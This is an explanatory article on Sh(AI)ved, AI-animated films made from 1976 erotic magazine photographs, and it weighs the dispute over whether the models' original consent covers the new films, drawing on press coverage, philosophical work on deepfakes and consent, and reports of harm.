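# Sh(AI)ved: AI films made from 1976 erotic photographs, and the dispute over consent

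## The films, their makers and the public reaction

Sh(AI)ved, also spelled "Shaived", is a collection of short films that the Norwegian company Multiformat made from erotic magazine photographs from 1976. Multiformat used generative AI to make the people in the photographs move and talk. The streaming service Cultpix released the collection in May 2026 and publicised it in Cannes during the film festival. By the next day, people on social media were objecting that the models had never agreed to appear in such films. Cultpix replied that the models were paid performers who had consented at the time.

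A model release is a signed agreement in which a photographed person permits stated uses of the pictures. A person's likeness is their recognisable appearance or voice. A sexual deepfake is a realistic image, made or altered with AI, that shows a real person in a sexual way that was never recorded. The dispute is partly about whether Sh(AI)ved counts as a set of sexual deepfakes, because the photographs were already erotic and the people in them had posed.

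### Makers and distributor

*AI restores 1970s erotic photo, spreads into film at Cannes*, published by the Indian news agency UNI on 19 May 2026, is the earliest dated report and names Thomas Meier of Multiformat as the project's developer. Little else is on record about Meier or the company, and the press coverage does not quote Meier. Rickard Gramfors, chief executive and co-founder of Cultpix, explained the project publicly instead, presenting the films as a way to start a discussion about how attitudes to such images have changed in fifty years.

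Cultpix, a Swedish subscription service for old genre films, opened on 7 April 2021. Its launch press release, Celluloid Junkie's *Cultpix Launched First Global Streaming Service for Classic Cult Films* (2021), names Gramfors and Patrick von Sychowski as co-founders and mentions more than 400 titles from before 1990, from horror and science fiction to erotica. The films came from the founding company, Klubb Super 8 of Stockholm, and over a dozen outside distributors, including the British Film Institute and Japan's Nikkatsu. In *AI-Generated Vintage Erotica Makes Its Cannes Debut*, written for the pop-culture site Nerdbot, Ali Khan (2026) describes a curated strand of vintage erotica that Cultpix runs with specialist rights holders. Cultpix was therefore already familiar with old erotic material when it released Sh(AI)ved under its name, but moving images generated by AI rather than filmed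 were new for the service.

Klubb Super 8 is Cultpix's parent company and the older of the two firms. It collects and releases Swedish exploitation films, which were cheap productions marketed on sex, violence or scandal. *Klubb Super 8*, a page in the online shop of the American home-video label Vinegar Syndrome, lists Cultpix as the firm's subsidiary. That page and the launch release both contradict Ali Khan, who describes Klubb Super 8 as Cultpix's distribution arm. Klubb Super 8 planned to sell Sh(AI)ved on Blu-ray and VHS, including a limited VHS edition, so it had its own commercial stake.

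### What the films contain

UNI listed the films' features as full-motion video, colour, synchronised sound, dialogue and voice-over. The source material was still photographs. IBTimes UK explained in *Shocking Adult Material Now May Look Innocent Today* that the makers used AI to fabricate both the movement and the continuity between shots, since nobody had filmed these scenes.

No outlet reported how many films there are or how long they run, and none described a scene. The word "colour" may mean that the AI coloured black-and-white photographs, or only that the films are in colour because the photographs were.

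It's also hard to tell how explicit the films are. IBTimes UK judged much of the original material remarkably tame by the standards of today's internet, and Gramfors says something similar. The culture magazine Far Out called the films porn in its headline. Landymore (2026), in *Fury Explodes at Short Films Using AI to Make Erotica of Women*, an article for the technology site Futurism, refers to people in "sexual poses", which could describe many kinds of pictures. These descriptions don't establish whether any of the films shows a sexual act that the photographs did not, which would matter a good deal in deciding whether the films are sexual deepfakes.

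Landymore's article reproduces a still from Cultpix's X account that shows two women and two men close together, all smiling and looking down at something outside the frame. The article's headline and one of the critics Landymore quoted mention only women. But men posed too, and any duty the makers had to ask the women for consent also applied to the men.

### Cannes, but not the festival

The 79th Cannes festival ran from 12 to 23 May 2026, according to Festival de Cannes' *Rules and Regulations Cannes Classics*. UNI placed the unveiling of Sh(AI)ved "on the sidelines", and Landymore wrote that the films premiered in Cannes but not at the actual festival. The association that runs the festival has sole discretion over which films enter the Official Selection, according to Festival de Cannes' 2026 regulations, *Feature Films in Official Selection*, so presenting films elsewhere in Cannes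 during the festival does not imply its endorsement. It is unclear what took place there, because no outlet named a venue, and UNI wrote of an "announcement" while Landymore wrote of a premiere.

Several writers treated the films as part of the Cannes Film Festival, which they were not. Ali Khan wrote that they debuted at the festival. IBTimes UK first placed them on the sidelines, but ended by treating the project as part of the festival's history of provocation. Far Out's *The Cannes Film Festival unveiled new AI-generated porn from the 1970s* is the clearest case. It accused Cannes of giving the films a platform, and called their presence at the same festival as a restored print of *The Devils*, Ken Russell's much-censored 1971 film, "cinematic heresy". That charge fails because the films were not in the festival. Far Out's other complaint, that the subjects had apparently not consented,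 doesn't depend on where the films were shown.

A larger AI production caused the same confusion that month. "Hell Grind" is a 95-minute action film by Higgsfield AI, whose makers generated every character, setting and prop. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was debuting at the Cannes Film Festival. In *Cannes Film Festival Says the Wall Street Journal Is Wrong*, Landymore recounts not finding the film on the official schedule and asking the organisers about it. A spokesperson answered that third parties had presented it at an industry event in the town, outside the official programme. Higgsfield's founder, Alex Mashrabov, had boasted on LinkedIn of a premiere "at Cannes". The director John Washburn replied that the venue, the Cinéma Olympia, is just an ordinary cinema in Cannes.

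Higgsfield then said in its defence that it had shown the film at the Marché du Film, the trade market alongside the festival, which it called an accredited part of the Cannes ecosystem. Landymore acknowledged the business link but pointed out that the market has no meaningful selection and will screen almost anything for a fee. The A.V. Club repeated the correction and blamed both Screen Daily and the Journal, but the festival's spokesperson had cited Screen Daily for the accurate version, so Screen Daily's part in the error is uncertain. The technique is old. Bleasdale, in *The sheer hell of Hell Grind, a fully AI-generated movie*, describes it as a publicist's trick of holding an event in Cannes during the festival and then publicising it.

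The comparison with "Hell Grind" is only partly useful. The festival's organisers explicitly denied that "Hell Grind" was on their programme, but nobody has published a similar statement from them about Sh(AI)ved. The claim that Sh(AI)ved was off-programme therefore rests on UNI's and Landymore's wording. They are probably right, and the outlets that said the films were in the festival cited no programme listing. Another difference is that the makers of "Hell Grind" generated its characters, while Multiformat started from photographs of real people.

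AI was already a contentious subject at Cannes. Demi Moore, a jury member, said that fighting it was a losing battle, and Guillermo del Toro swore at it to loud applause. News outlets also disagreed about the festival's rules. Film Stories' *Cannes 2026 and the unanswered question about AI in cinema* (2026) reported that new rules kept filmmakers who use certain kinds of AI out of the competition, while Newsday reported that the festival was issuing no decree against AI films. Neither report is relevant to Sh(AI)ved, which no outlet described as a submission.

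### The reaction

The first reports treated the films as a story about taste and censorship. UNI discussed them alongside *The Devils* and recent retrospectives: an "Eros" season at Quentin Tarantino's cinema in Los Angeles and a Swedish Film Institute programme on Sweden's permissive cinema. On 20 May Ali Khan called the project an interesting experiment. Neither asked whether the models had consented.

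People on social media objected to the films over consent. Landymore's 24 May article in Futurism quotes two of them. A commentator on Bluesky argued that, statistically, at least a few of the models must have died, so the makers were using AI to "reanimate" dead women for pornography without their consent. On X, another person called it "a vile, horrific crime" to simulate porn of people who had not consented. The X post's ID number, which encodes the time of posting, dates it to the early hours of 20 May, Universal Time. The objection was therefore public within about a day of UNI's report, and probably before many people had seen the films.

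Cultpix defended the project against critics from its official X account. According to Landymore, one reply described the project as an experiment and said the company wanted to hear opinions for and against it. Another responded to the objection about consent by saying that these were "paid [performers] who consented to have their hanky panky recorded", and that Cultpix and its partners had "added motion and sound". Landymore inserted "[performers]" in place of Cultpix's own word for the models. Landymore gives no dates for the replies, which must have appeared by 24 May.

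That second reply is the only public statement on consent in the coverage by anyone behind the films, and it came with no supporting document. It also addresses a somewhat different complaint from the one on X. The critics objected to what Multiformat had done with the photographs half a century later, and nobody had claimed that the original sessions took place without the models' agreement.

Landymore wrote of an uproar but gave no figures for posts, complaints or viewers, so it is unclear how many people were angry. IBTimes UK found the project ethically murky, and Far Out dismissed it as a publicity stunt that had clearly worked. Both Far Out and Landymore linked it to that year's scandal over the chatbot Grok, which people had used to make sexualised images of real women and children.

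As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that Cultpix withdrew the films, that anyone made a formal complaint, or that Meier or any of the models has commented. There is also no sign that the discs and tapes were released. In June 2026 Vinegar Syndrome was selling five Klubb Super 8 Blu-rays, including *The Bleeder* and *Anita: Swedish Nymphet*, but not Sh(AI)ved. This is weak evidence of a delay, because Klubb Super 8 could sell a disc elsewhere and the press reports had given no release date. With so little coverage, a small release or a private complaint could easily have gone unnoticed.

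### What remains undocumented

UNI, IBTimes UK, Far Out and Landymore all credit the trade paper Variety for their basic facts, and Ali Khan has the same quotations from Gramfors. So their agreement on who made the films and what is in them counts as closer to one account than five. All five leave the following questions open.

- The magazine. Landymore wrote of a single erotic magazine from 1976, UNI of "magazine photo spreads", which could come from several. Nobody gave a title, a publisher or a country. A Norwegian maker and a Swedish distributor make a Scandinavian magazine plausible, but that is a guess, and the country affects which law and which customs of the trade applied to the shoot.

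- The models. There are no names and no total, and nothing on how many are still alive. The Bluesky commentator's inference about deaths is reasonable, since a model who was 25 in 1976 would be about 75 in 2026, but it is an inference from age alone.

- The agreement. No model release has surfaced, nor any description of what one permitted. Cultpix's word is all there is for the payment as well as for the consent.

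- The rights holder. It is unclear who owns the copyright in the photographs and whether Multiformat or Cultpix obtained a licence. A licence from the photographer or publisher could authorise copying the pictures without showing what the models had agreed to.

- The AI tools. Nobody named the software, or explained how Multiformat chose the words that the people on screen speak and the voices that speak them.

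- Any attempt to reach the models. Landymore asked in print whether anyone had contacted the women and had no answer to report. Missing coverage can't prove that no one tried. Still, when critics challenged Cultpix on exactly this point, the quoted reply appealed to consent given in 1976 and mentioned no recent contact, and a company that had tracked down even one willing model would have had every reason to say so.

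## The case for the films

Cultpix has not published a full defence of Sh(AI)ved. Gramfors's statement and the replies on X contain four arguments, each only a sentence or two long. They concern the models' consent, the small part AI played, the innocence of the pictures and the value of an experiment. A defender could strengthen most of them considerably.

### Cultpix's own arguments

The claim about payment and consent matters most, because it would separate Sh(AI)ved from the usual sexual deepfake. *Pornographic aura, AI and the value of authenticity* (Easterbrook-Smith, 2025) describes how those deepfakes put one person's face on another person's body and take away the agency of both. Most of the faces belong to celebrities who never agreed to appear. If Cultpix is right, the people in Sh(AI)ved chose to pose for erotic pictures in 1976 and were paid for it. No outlet has reported any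 face-swapping, so the models presumably appear with their own faces and bodies. But whether the 1976 permission also covers AI films depends on an agreement that nobody has produced.

Cultpix's argument, "We added motion and sound", is weaker because the films also have dialogue and voice-over, so a person or software chose words for the models to speak. Cultpix presumably meant that the nudity and the poses were already in the photographs. A more defensible argument is that Multiformat made a new work and left the old one alone, since anyone who owns the magazine can still see the photographs as the publisher printed them.

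Gramfors's remark that the pictures now seem "remarkably innocent" is partly an observation about taste. It also suggests an argument, which Gramfors didn't spell out, that a model has little to fear from a film based on pictures that would shock hardly anyone now. This argument is somewhat persuasive for the photographs but less so for the films, which may be more explicit. A model may also object to a film even if viewers find it tame.

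Cannes audiences had already seen old erotica presented this way in 2002, when the Directors' Fortnight, an independent programme that runs alongside the festival, showed "The Good Old Naughty Days", a 67-minute compilation of silent sex films from the early twentieth century. Its director, Michel Reilhac, made much the same point as Gramfors in *Polissons et galipettes* (the compilation's French title), where he finds the old films "fresh and naïve" beside modern ones. The credits in Unifrance's *Good old naughty days* include a composer, an editor and two sound recordists, so these silent films also gained sound decades later. According to Quinzaine des cinéastes' *Polissons et galipettes*, the performers were friends and local prostitutes working for a few cents, and all of them asked to remain anonymous. Some wore wigs and false moustaches. This is a useful precedent for a defender of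 Sh(AI)ved, because a respected programme showed the films even though the performers had reason to worry about exposure. But the compilation showed only what they had done in front of a camera.

The remaining defence is that the films were an experiment. Gramfors spoke of a conversation between "past risqué aesthetics and new technology", but the conversation that followed was mostly about consent, which Gramfors's statement doesn't mention. A defender could still claim this as a result. The censors of the 1970s objected to such pictures because they were indecent, whereas the critics of 2026 hardly mentioned nudity and asked whether the models had agreed. The films did bring out this change in attitudes over fifty years. But there would have been much less to discuss if Cultpix had shown new agreements from the models, so the result depends on what the critics object to.

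### Arguments a defender could add

A magazine sold the photographs as erotica in 1976, and anyone who bought the issue saw the same faces and bodies. So Multiformat revealed nothing private, unlike someone who leaks an intimate picture. This is a good answer to the charge of exposing the models, but it doesn't help much against the complaint that the films show them doing and saying new things.

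A defender could also call the critics condescending. Easterbrook-Smith notes that people often approach pornography first through harm and danger rather than as a cultural product, and quotes the line "every porn scene is a record of people at work". On that view, nobody should assume that a person who posed nude in 1976 was a victim then or is ashamed now. Some of the models might enjoy the films. Performers have also used AI for their own purposes. In 2023 the adult performer Sophie Dee launched an app, trained on Dee's own image, voice and life story, that sold subscribers chat, pictures and short videos. So AI erotica based on a real person isn't wrong in itself. But Dee launched that app and knew what it would do. Respecting adults' agreements means keeping to their terms, so this argument gives Cultpix little support until someone knows what the terms were.

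Defenders can also point to the long history of altering old pictures. Watkins and Williams (2025), in *Colourised histories, reading digital/analogue photography and film archives now*, trace digital colourisation of black-and-white images back to the 1980s. American companies coloured 24 Hollywood films, including *Casablanca*, to make old libraries more valuable to cable television. Directors and actors protested, and the dispute led to the National Film Preservation Act of 1988. Yet the companies had worked from video copies and left the original film in the archive. A defender can say that the AI films likewise leave the 1976 magazine unaltered, and that a commercial motive is nothing new. But the 1980s dispute was about authorship, copyright and ownership, not about whether the actors had consented to the kind of film they appeared in.

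### The comparison with "They Shall Not Grow Old"

Peter Jackson's documentary "They Shall Not Grow Old" (2018) is a better comparison, because it altered pictures of real people who were not acting. Jackson made it from First World War footage held by Britain's Imperial War Museum, and the Philadelphia Inquirer's *They Shall Not Grow Old* (2019) describes how. The hand-cranked cameras had run at 10 to 18 frames per second and modern projection runs at 24, so Jackson's team created extra frames using digital information from the real frames on either side. They coloured 300 shots, enough for about half the running time, and took the colours of grass, earth and trees from thousands of photographs Jackson had taken in France. Lip readers worked out what the soldiers were saying, and actors spoke some of the words. The team also recorded period howitzers firing and bullets hitting sandbags.

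Jackson justified adding colour by arguing that the cameramen were government employees whose job was to record the soldiers' daily life, which was in colour. He said they used black and white only because they had nothing else.

The film helps Cultpix's case mainly because of how it handled consent, not because of its colour. The soldiers had died by 2018 and had never agreed to let actors speak for them. If an admired film can do this to real people, then neither the added movement and voices nor the lack of fresh consent is enough, on its own, to condemn Sh(AI)ved, and critics need a further objection.

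Jackson also took liberties. Jolly, in *Oh what a lovely war*, points out that the film combines separate archive images in one frame and passes off training exercises as battles. Meyer (2019), in *Sound and Silence in Peter Jackson's They Shall Not Grow Old*, observes that a modern lip reader interpreted the soldiers' words, and asks how far the voices reflect the accents and pronunciation of the time. Such methods predate computers. The historian Ana Carden-Coyne, whose comments appear in the University of Manchester's *They Shall Not Grow Old*, mentions the war photographer Frank Hurley, who combined several images into single dramatic ones. So a defender of the AI films can fairly say that the documentary is not strictly faithful to its sources.

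The two projects differ mainly in their evidence. Jackson's team had film of the soldiers moving, so each new frame sits between two real ones a fraction of a second apart, and the lip readers had moving lips to read. The narration comes from 120 veterans, and in Flicks' *Peter Jackson interview* the director explains that the team used only accounts that other veterans backed up. Multiformat had still photographs, with no moving lips to read, and no one has mentioned a recording of any model's voice. However much of the movement the software invented, the dialogue can match what the models really said only by accident.

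Jackson's justification doesn't apply here either. The wartime cameramen could not have shot ordinary colour film with sound, but by 1976 anyone who wanted to make a sex film could. The photographer and the publisher wanted stills, and a model might have agreed to stills but refused a film. A wrong guess is also more serious here. A lip reader who misjudges a soldier's remark about dinner does little harm, but an invented performance in an erotic film attributes sexual behaviour to a real person.

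Sh(AI)ved is fairly open about how it was made. Its title contains "AI", and Cultpix announced how Multiformat had made it. The Imperial War Museums let others colourise their material only if viewers can clearly tell they are looking at an artistic rendition, for instance through a gradual change from black and white to colour. Jackson's film opens with a long stretch of unimproved footage, although Jackson attributed this to the budget.

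Watkins and Williams describe a case where this was missing. In 2021 Vice magazine published an interview with the colouriser Matt Loughrey about photographs of prisoners from Tuol Sleng, a Khmer Rouge prison in Cambodia where thousands were murdered. Loughrey spoke of restoring and colouring the pictures, and discussed the prisoners' smiles as if they were real, although the process had added them. Vice withdrew the article within two days. Cultpix hasn't deceived anyone in this way, and its source material is far less grave. But the Auschwitz museum also attacked Loughrey for animating one of its registration photographs, which it called "disturbing, painful and disrespectful". A label doesn't answer that objection, because it is about how Loughrey treated the person in the picture.

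### Historical value

If the films taught viewers something about the 1970s, that would be a reason to make them even if they did some harm. Far Out thinks they can't. The decade's real adult films are so well known that people call the period the "Golden Age of Porn", and anyone curious about its attitudes can watch *Deep Throat* or *The Opening of Misty Beethoven* instead of fake ones.

Cultpix already streams real vintage erotica, so Sh(AI)ved doesn't replace it. The better reply is that American feature films are poor evidence of what people elsewhere bought and looked at. Larsson (2024), in *Pornography and Transnationality*, studies Hälle, a small Swedish community near the Norwegian border. Swedish law on pornography was more liberal than Norwegian law in the 1970s, and Norwegians crossed the border to buy sexually explicit material and to consume it on the spot. A Scandinavian magazine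 from 1976 might document this in a way that *Deep Throat* doesn't, but nobody has established that the source photographs came from one.

This reply is a much stronger argument for the magazine than for the films. A historian would want the original pages, with their captions, advertisements and price, but animating the people on those pages adds nothing from 1976.

A defender could answer that few people will ever look at an old magazine and that movement attracts viewers. The film historian Luke McKernan considered the same argument about Jackson's project. *Colouring the past* (McKernan, 2018) grants that a coloured film might reach young people who know nothing of black-and-white footage, and that the originals would remain available. McKernan still rejected the idea, because film stock of the period barely registered red, so nobody could work out the true colours from the grey tones.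 He also thought that viewers come to understand old films through the effort of watching them as they are. After seeing the finished documentary, he called the colour "palpably false" but the use of the veterans' interviews superb. Meyer, too, valued the sound most, including the reconstructed noise of harness, birdsong and falling roof tiles, because the war had been loud and the surviving film was silent.

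Added sound can therefore have historical value when it comes from witnesses or restores something that was certainly there. A voice-over in which a model or the photographer described the 1976 session would have given Sh(AI)ved a historical source and greatly strengthened the consent argument. Nothing in the coverage suggests that Cultpix or Multiformat recorded such a voice-over.

There is little evidence for Far Out's further accusation that the project passes AI off as archival work or restoration. "Restores" is UNI's word and doesn't appear in Gramfors's quoted statements, and IBTimes UK reports that the creators presented the films as reinterpretation rather than preservation. The films could still confuse viewers. The Archival Producers Alliance, a group of documentary makers and researchers, warns in MIT Open Documentary Lab's *Best Practices for Use of Generative AI in Documentaries*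 that careless use of generative AI can "permanently muddy the historical record". Sh(AI)ved isn't a documentary, but a clip circulating without its title could pass for a 1970s film, and a VHS edition would strengthen that impression.

Aurélie Petit, a film scholar at Concordia University in Montreal, has used AI to revisit old erotica without animating any photographed person. *Black Pudding*, published in December 2025, describes Petit's project based on a lost animated film of the same name. Nancy Edell made the film in 1969, and it is the first known pornographic animation directed by a woman. Petit found eleven written descriptions of it, from festival reviews to a British Film Institute entry, and put each into a prompt with a standard summary. Three AI pornography generators then produced 90 still images. Petit wanted to speculate about what the film might have looked like, rather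 than recreate it, and to find out what the generators could and couldn't do.

The images were informative mostly about the generators. Every woman generated by Unstable Diffusion, one of the three, had pale skin and fitted dated Western standards of beauty, although the prompts were fairly neutral. The same bias need not appear in Sh(AI)ved, because Multiformat's photographs would have fixed the models' skin and build much more firmly than a text prompt can. But a photograph doesn't fix how a person moves or talks, so the software's training has more influence there. Viewers who take the films as a guide to the sexual manners of 1976 may be seeing patterns from whatever videos the developers used for training.

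Petit's project has a stronger claim to historical value than Sh(AI)ved. The original is missing, which left room for speculation, and Petit published the sources and the prompt, so readers can tell what came from where. The project also raises consent problems because, as Petit acknowledges, developers usually train such generators on work whose authors never agreed to it. Still, it shows that Cultpix could have staged a discussion about AI and old erotica without using anyone's likeness.

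Easterbrook-Smith argues that viewers value conventional pornography partly as a record of something that happened between particular people, and that they enjoy judging whether the pleasure is real. Generated scenes like those in the films record no such event, so viewers have nothing to judge. This is a theoretical argument about what viewers enjoy, and it mainly concerns AI material that imitates nobody in particular. The posed photographs from 1976 aren't reliable evidence of anyone's pleasure either, but they do record that these people were in front of a camera and how a photographer thought they should look to sell a magazine.

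Easterbrook-Smith allows that AI material based on a real performer could be more interesting than a wholly invented scene, because viewers can compare it with genuine pictures of the same person, provided they have access to them. Sh(AI)ved could meet that condition, since the photographs exist. But no outlet has reported that Cultpix shows them with the films, and without the magazine's title viewers can't easily look for them. Printing the original spreads in the Blu-ray booklet would let people see which parts come from 1976.

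## The case against the films

The critics' central claim is that agreeing to pose for a photograph is not agreeing to a new sexual performance, so showing viewers the original photographs would not satisfy them. The people in the magazine decided in 1976 what to do in front of the camera, and could presumably have refused a pose. In the films, Multiformat and its software decided how those people move and what they say.

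Landymore considers Sh(AI)ved worse than most generative AI because it directly transforms the likenesses of real people, whereas most generative AI vaguely mixes many artists' work. Landymore also writes, too hastily, that the films show those people in sexual poses "without their permission". If Cultpix is right about 1976, the models did permit the poses, so the critics need an argument about what happened to the pictures afterwards. The social media posts and articles contain little argument of that kind.

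### Benn's argument about consent

The philosopher Claire Benn (2025), in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, makes such an argument about deepfakes in general. The usual objections to deepfake pornography, that it corrupts viewers, encourages sexual violence or degrades women as a group, concern people other than the one in the picture. They also depend on evidence about the effects of pornography that is hard to establish. Benn sympathises with these objections but asks what complaint the person in the picture has against whoever made it. The answer isn't obvious, because the scene never happened and nobody touched that person, whereas making ordinary pornography can involve abusing the performer.

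Benn first distinguishes an act from an image of it. A witness may give evidence in a British court, but nobody may photograph them doing so. Conversely, a journalist may photograph a war crime. If a hidden camera films a couple having sex in an Airbnb, the camera's owner wrongs them even though they both agreed to the sex. A sexual image therefore requires consent separate from any consent to the act.

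According to Benn, an image can be "of" a person in two ways. It can look like them, or it can have a "material connection" to them, as a photograph does because it records light from their body. Susan Sontag thought that people would prefer even a faded, barely legible photograph of Shakespeare to another fine portrait by Holbein, and Benn takes this as a sign of how much the physical link matters. Resemblance alone isn't enough. In Hilary Putnam's example, an ant crawling over sand happens to trace a caricature of Winston Churchill, but it hasn't depicted him. Resemblance isn't necessary either, since a photograph of someone's feet or blurred outline is still a photograph of that person. But Benn thinks a person's claim gets stronger as the resemblance increases.

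The paper's reviewers raised two difficult cases. A photographer is as much a cause of a picture as the person in it, yet nobody would call it a picture of the photographer. And if someone leaves a handprint in the wet paint of a fence, it seems odd that an artist should need their permission to use the print in a pornographic image. Benn admits that no answer will satisfy everyone. She replies that people with only a causal link to an image might reasonably object to some uses, for instance if a racist terrorist group adopted the handprint as its symbol, and then sets purely causal links aside. This part of the paper is weak, but it makes little difference to Sh(AI)ved, because the photographs show the models' own bodies.

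Benn then argues that the material connection survives editing. Photographers proposed combining negatives as early as the 1850s, and Victorian portrait studios slimmed waists and removed freckles. Phone apps now apply filters before the user takes the picture, so there is no unedited original. Benn concludes that the line between photographs and altered images is too blurred to justify requiring consent for only one of them. The connection can still break if the changes are radical enough. Someone who takes a single pixel from a photograph to colour the skin in a sex scene may not need the photographed person's permission. Benn leaves the exact limit open and notes that it will matter for image generators. If the connection never breaks, everyone whose pictures helped train a generator could object to any pornography it produces.

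To explain how an innocent picture becomes pornography, Benn uses a definition from the philosopher Michael Rea, under which material counts as pornography if it's reasonable to believe that most of its intended audience will use it as pornography. Rea's example is a nude photograph of Marilyn Monroe, which would be pornography in Hustler but was not in Life. So a person who adds sexual content to a picture, or moves a beach photograph to a hard-core website, can turn it into pornography, and then needs the consent of whoever is in it.

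Benn prefers this account to the more familiar ones of defamation and invasion of privacy. A deepfake may show nothing that makes the person look depraved or ridiculous, and it reveals nothing about their real sex life. So the magazine's earlier publication of the pictures does not answer her objection. Benn also notes that a deepfake can be objectionable even if the kind of sex it shows carries no stigma in the person's society. By that reasoning, the models' consent matters even if Gramfors is right that the pictures now look innocent.

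### Models who had already agreed to erotic pictures

Both of Benn's connections apply to Sh(AI)ved, since the films start from photographs of the models and apparently keep their faces and bodies. The material connection would hold even if nobody alive could recognise the models.

But Benn's main cases start from non-sexual pictures, and the need for consent arises when someone turns them into pornography. The 1976 photographs probably met Rea's definition of pornography already. Benn says a person's consent is necessary for the act, the taking of the photograph and its distribution. If Cultpix is right, the models agreed to all three. Benn shows that editing a photograph can't remove the need for consent, but here the models may have satisfied that need half a century ago. The paper doesn't claim that every edit requires a fresh agreement. Such a rule would be absurd, since a publisher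 would have to ask again before cropping a picture.

The critics therefore need the further premise that consent to one sexual image doesn't extend to a substantially different sexual image made from it. This premise is plausible, and it extends Benn's reasoning. If consent to an act doesn't include consent to being recorded, then consent to a picture of one act shouldn't include consent to a picture of another. If a model agreed to a nude portrait and the publisher later pasted the model's body into a picture of intercourse, hardly anyone would say that the agreement covered the second picture, although both are erotic.

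The word "substantially" is hard to apply here. A film adds little to the photograph if the four people in Cultpix's publicity image laugh and turn their heads, but it is close to the pasted picture if they have sex. It's unclear where Sh(AI)ved falls in that range. The dialogue strengthens the critics' case even if the films are tame, because someone who agreed to be looked at in a magazine did not thereby agree to be given lines to speak. The critics' case also assumes that the models' releases did not already permit such films.

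Suppose a release did permit every future use. Benn discusses a similar case, in which people accept a website's terms and conditions when they upload pictures. One of her replies is that this is barely consent, because users don't understand what they are accepting and can't practically refuse a service they depend on. Only the first reason applies to the 1976 models. They could probably have turned down the job, but they could not have understood that a computer would one day make them move and talk.

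Benn also replies that consent to sex and sexual images works differently from other consent, so people "arguably" can't give it as a blank cheque. Her example is an unconscious patient, whose nominated proxy may approve medical treatment but may not agree to sex or pornography on the patient's behalf. The example shows that nobody can give this kind of consent for someone else, which is a good reason to think a licence from the magazine's publisher wouldn't be enough. It is weaker evidence against blank cheques, because a model who signs one is deciding for themselves. Critics of Sh(AI)ved would need a fuller account of sexual consent to override a broadly worded release, and Benn says that such an account is beyond the scope of the paper.

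A defender might instead deny that the films are pornography. If most Cultpix subscribers watch them as curiosities, the films fail Rea's test and Benn's conclusion doesn't apply to them directly. This defence isn't very promising, because Cultpix would have to argue that its erotica isn't for arousal. Benn also thinks that other uses of a person's image probably need consent, such as advertising a product or making someone appear to give a political speech.

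Benn also considers the objection that her account treats deepfakes of adults and of children as equally wrong. She answers that children can never consent, whereas adults sometimes can, and that adults may have special obligations towards children that make the violation worse. Her argument therefore does not rule out AI erotica of adults who have approved it, like Sophie Dee's app. She adds in a note that consent may not be enough, because pornography could harm other people even if everyone in it agreed.

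The further premise doesn't rule out every unforeseen use of erotic pictures. The student magazine 34th Street (2026) recalls one such use. Someone tore out and scanned the Playboy centrefold of the Swedish model Lena Forsén, and it became one of the first images that engineers used to test digital image processing. 34th Street places this in a long history of misogyny in computing. Like the Sh(AI)ved models, Forsén had posed for an erotic magazine, and others then used her picture for a purpose unrelated to the shoot. But using a photograph as a test image doesn't create a new sexual performance. Someone could therefore object to Sh(AI)ved on Benn's grounds without objecting to the test image, or could object to both for other reasons.

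### Evidence of harm

Benn argues that images can wrong people without harming them, so the objection about consent doesn't depend on showing that any model has suffered. Harm still affects how serious the wrong is. The available evidence of harm is mostly individual testimony and general statements by researchers, and it concerns people in rather different situations.

Tech Times UK's *'I Felt Utterly Degraded'* (2026) describes the experience of Narinder Kaur, a 54-year-old British broadcaster. More than 20 pornographic deepfake images and videos of Kaur circulated on X despite repeated reports to the police, and the abuse also affected Kaur's family. This is only one person's experience. Because Kaur is a public figure, many people who saw the fakes would have known who they showed, whereas few viewers of Sh(AI)ved could name anyone in it. Kaur was also the target of abusers, and there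 is no sign that Multiformat meant to humiliate anybody.

Researchers describe similar effects among victims of deepfake porn. In KTH's *Turning deepfake porn into a design challenge* (2025), Alejandra Gómez Ortega, who studies such images at the Swedish university with Madeline Balaam, says that victims are "absolutely horrified" and that the experience deeply affects how they see themselves and relate to others. Both researchers strongly disagree that the problem will fade as society gets used to fake content. This is relevant to Gramfors's argument because the people in the pictures may still mind long after viewers are no longer shocked.

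But Gómez Ortega made the statement in an interview, and the article gives no sample or figures to support it. The project's photo booth gives volunteers a print hinting at what a suggestive fake of them might look like. Visitors responded with surprise, awkward laughter and conversations about privacy, but the booth isn't a test of harm either, because they had chosen to take part and the pictures were mild.

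Adult performers are a closer comparison, because they too agreed to appear in sexual images. In May 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that developers were using performers' work as training data for generated bodies, which could then compete with the performers for customers. Other people use AI to re-create a performer's whole likeness, and may show the copy in sex acts the performer never agreed to or use it to scam the performer's fans. Performers already have little protection because society marginalises them.

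Anne Craanen, a researcher at ISD, which studies extremism and disinformation, spoke to the magazine about the psychological effects. ISD's *Nonconsensual AI deepfakes are hurting adult content creators* (2026) summarises "embodied harms", the idea that deepfakes do real physiological and psychological damage.

Public discussion of face-swapped pornography has mostly been about the person whose face appears. The reports about performers are also about the person whose body appears, often under a stranger's face. Benn's material connection gives that person a claim even if no viewer could identify them.

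The performers' complaints also support the further premise that the critics need. Cultpix assumed in its reply on X that a person who has consented to one sexual recording has little to complain about when someone makes another from it, but some performers clearly disagree. Journalists tend to interview people who have a complaint, and neither MIT Technology Review's reporting nor ISD's summary of it is a survey, so readers can't tell from them what share of performers or retired magazine models would object.

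Some of the harms performers face hardly apply to the models. A person of about 75 who posed in 1976 is unlikely to lose work to an AI double or to have fans a scammer could deceive.

The films could cause similar distress, but only if a model, or someone close to them, found out about them. The chance of this seems fairly low for an unnamed person in a small release, but press coverage and a publicity still have already reached people well beyond Cultpix's subscribers. The passing of fifty years could reduce the risk of distress or add to it, because faces are harder to recognise but some models may have families who never knew about the magazine. Most copies of a 1976 magazine would have ended up in attics or bins, whereas digital copies are harder to escape. Digital Watch's *Non-consensual deepfakes, consent, and power in synthetic media* argues that victims often lose control of their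 digital identity permanently, because anyone can copy a file endlessly and move it between countries.

The films would plausibly upset some of the models, but there is no evidence yet that they have upset any. Models who have died cannot be distressed, so any wrong to them must have a different basis.

### Why the Grok scandal mattered

Events on X the previous winter help explain the speed of the reaction in May 2026. In late December 2025 Elon Musk announced that users could edit any image on the platform with one click, using the chatbot Grok. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that by 3 January people were using the feature on a mass scale to undress women and children in images. X restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical limits on undressing people on 14 January. Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia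 and the United States opened investigations.

Far Out criticised Sh(AI)ved by citing the best-known figures from the Grok scandal, writing that Grok had generated three million sexualised images in 11 days, 23,000 of which appeared to show children. It then called the films "another instance" of AI turning people into adult film stars, apparently without their consent. The figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) and measure something slightly different.

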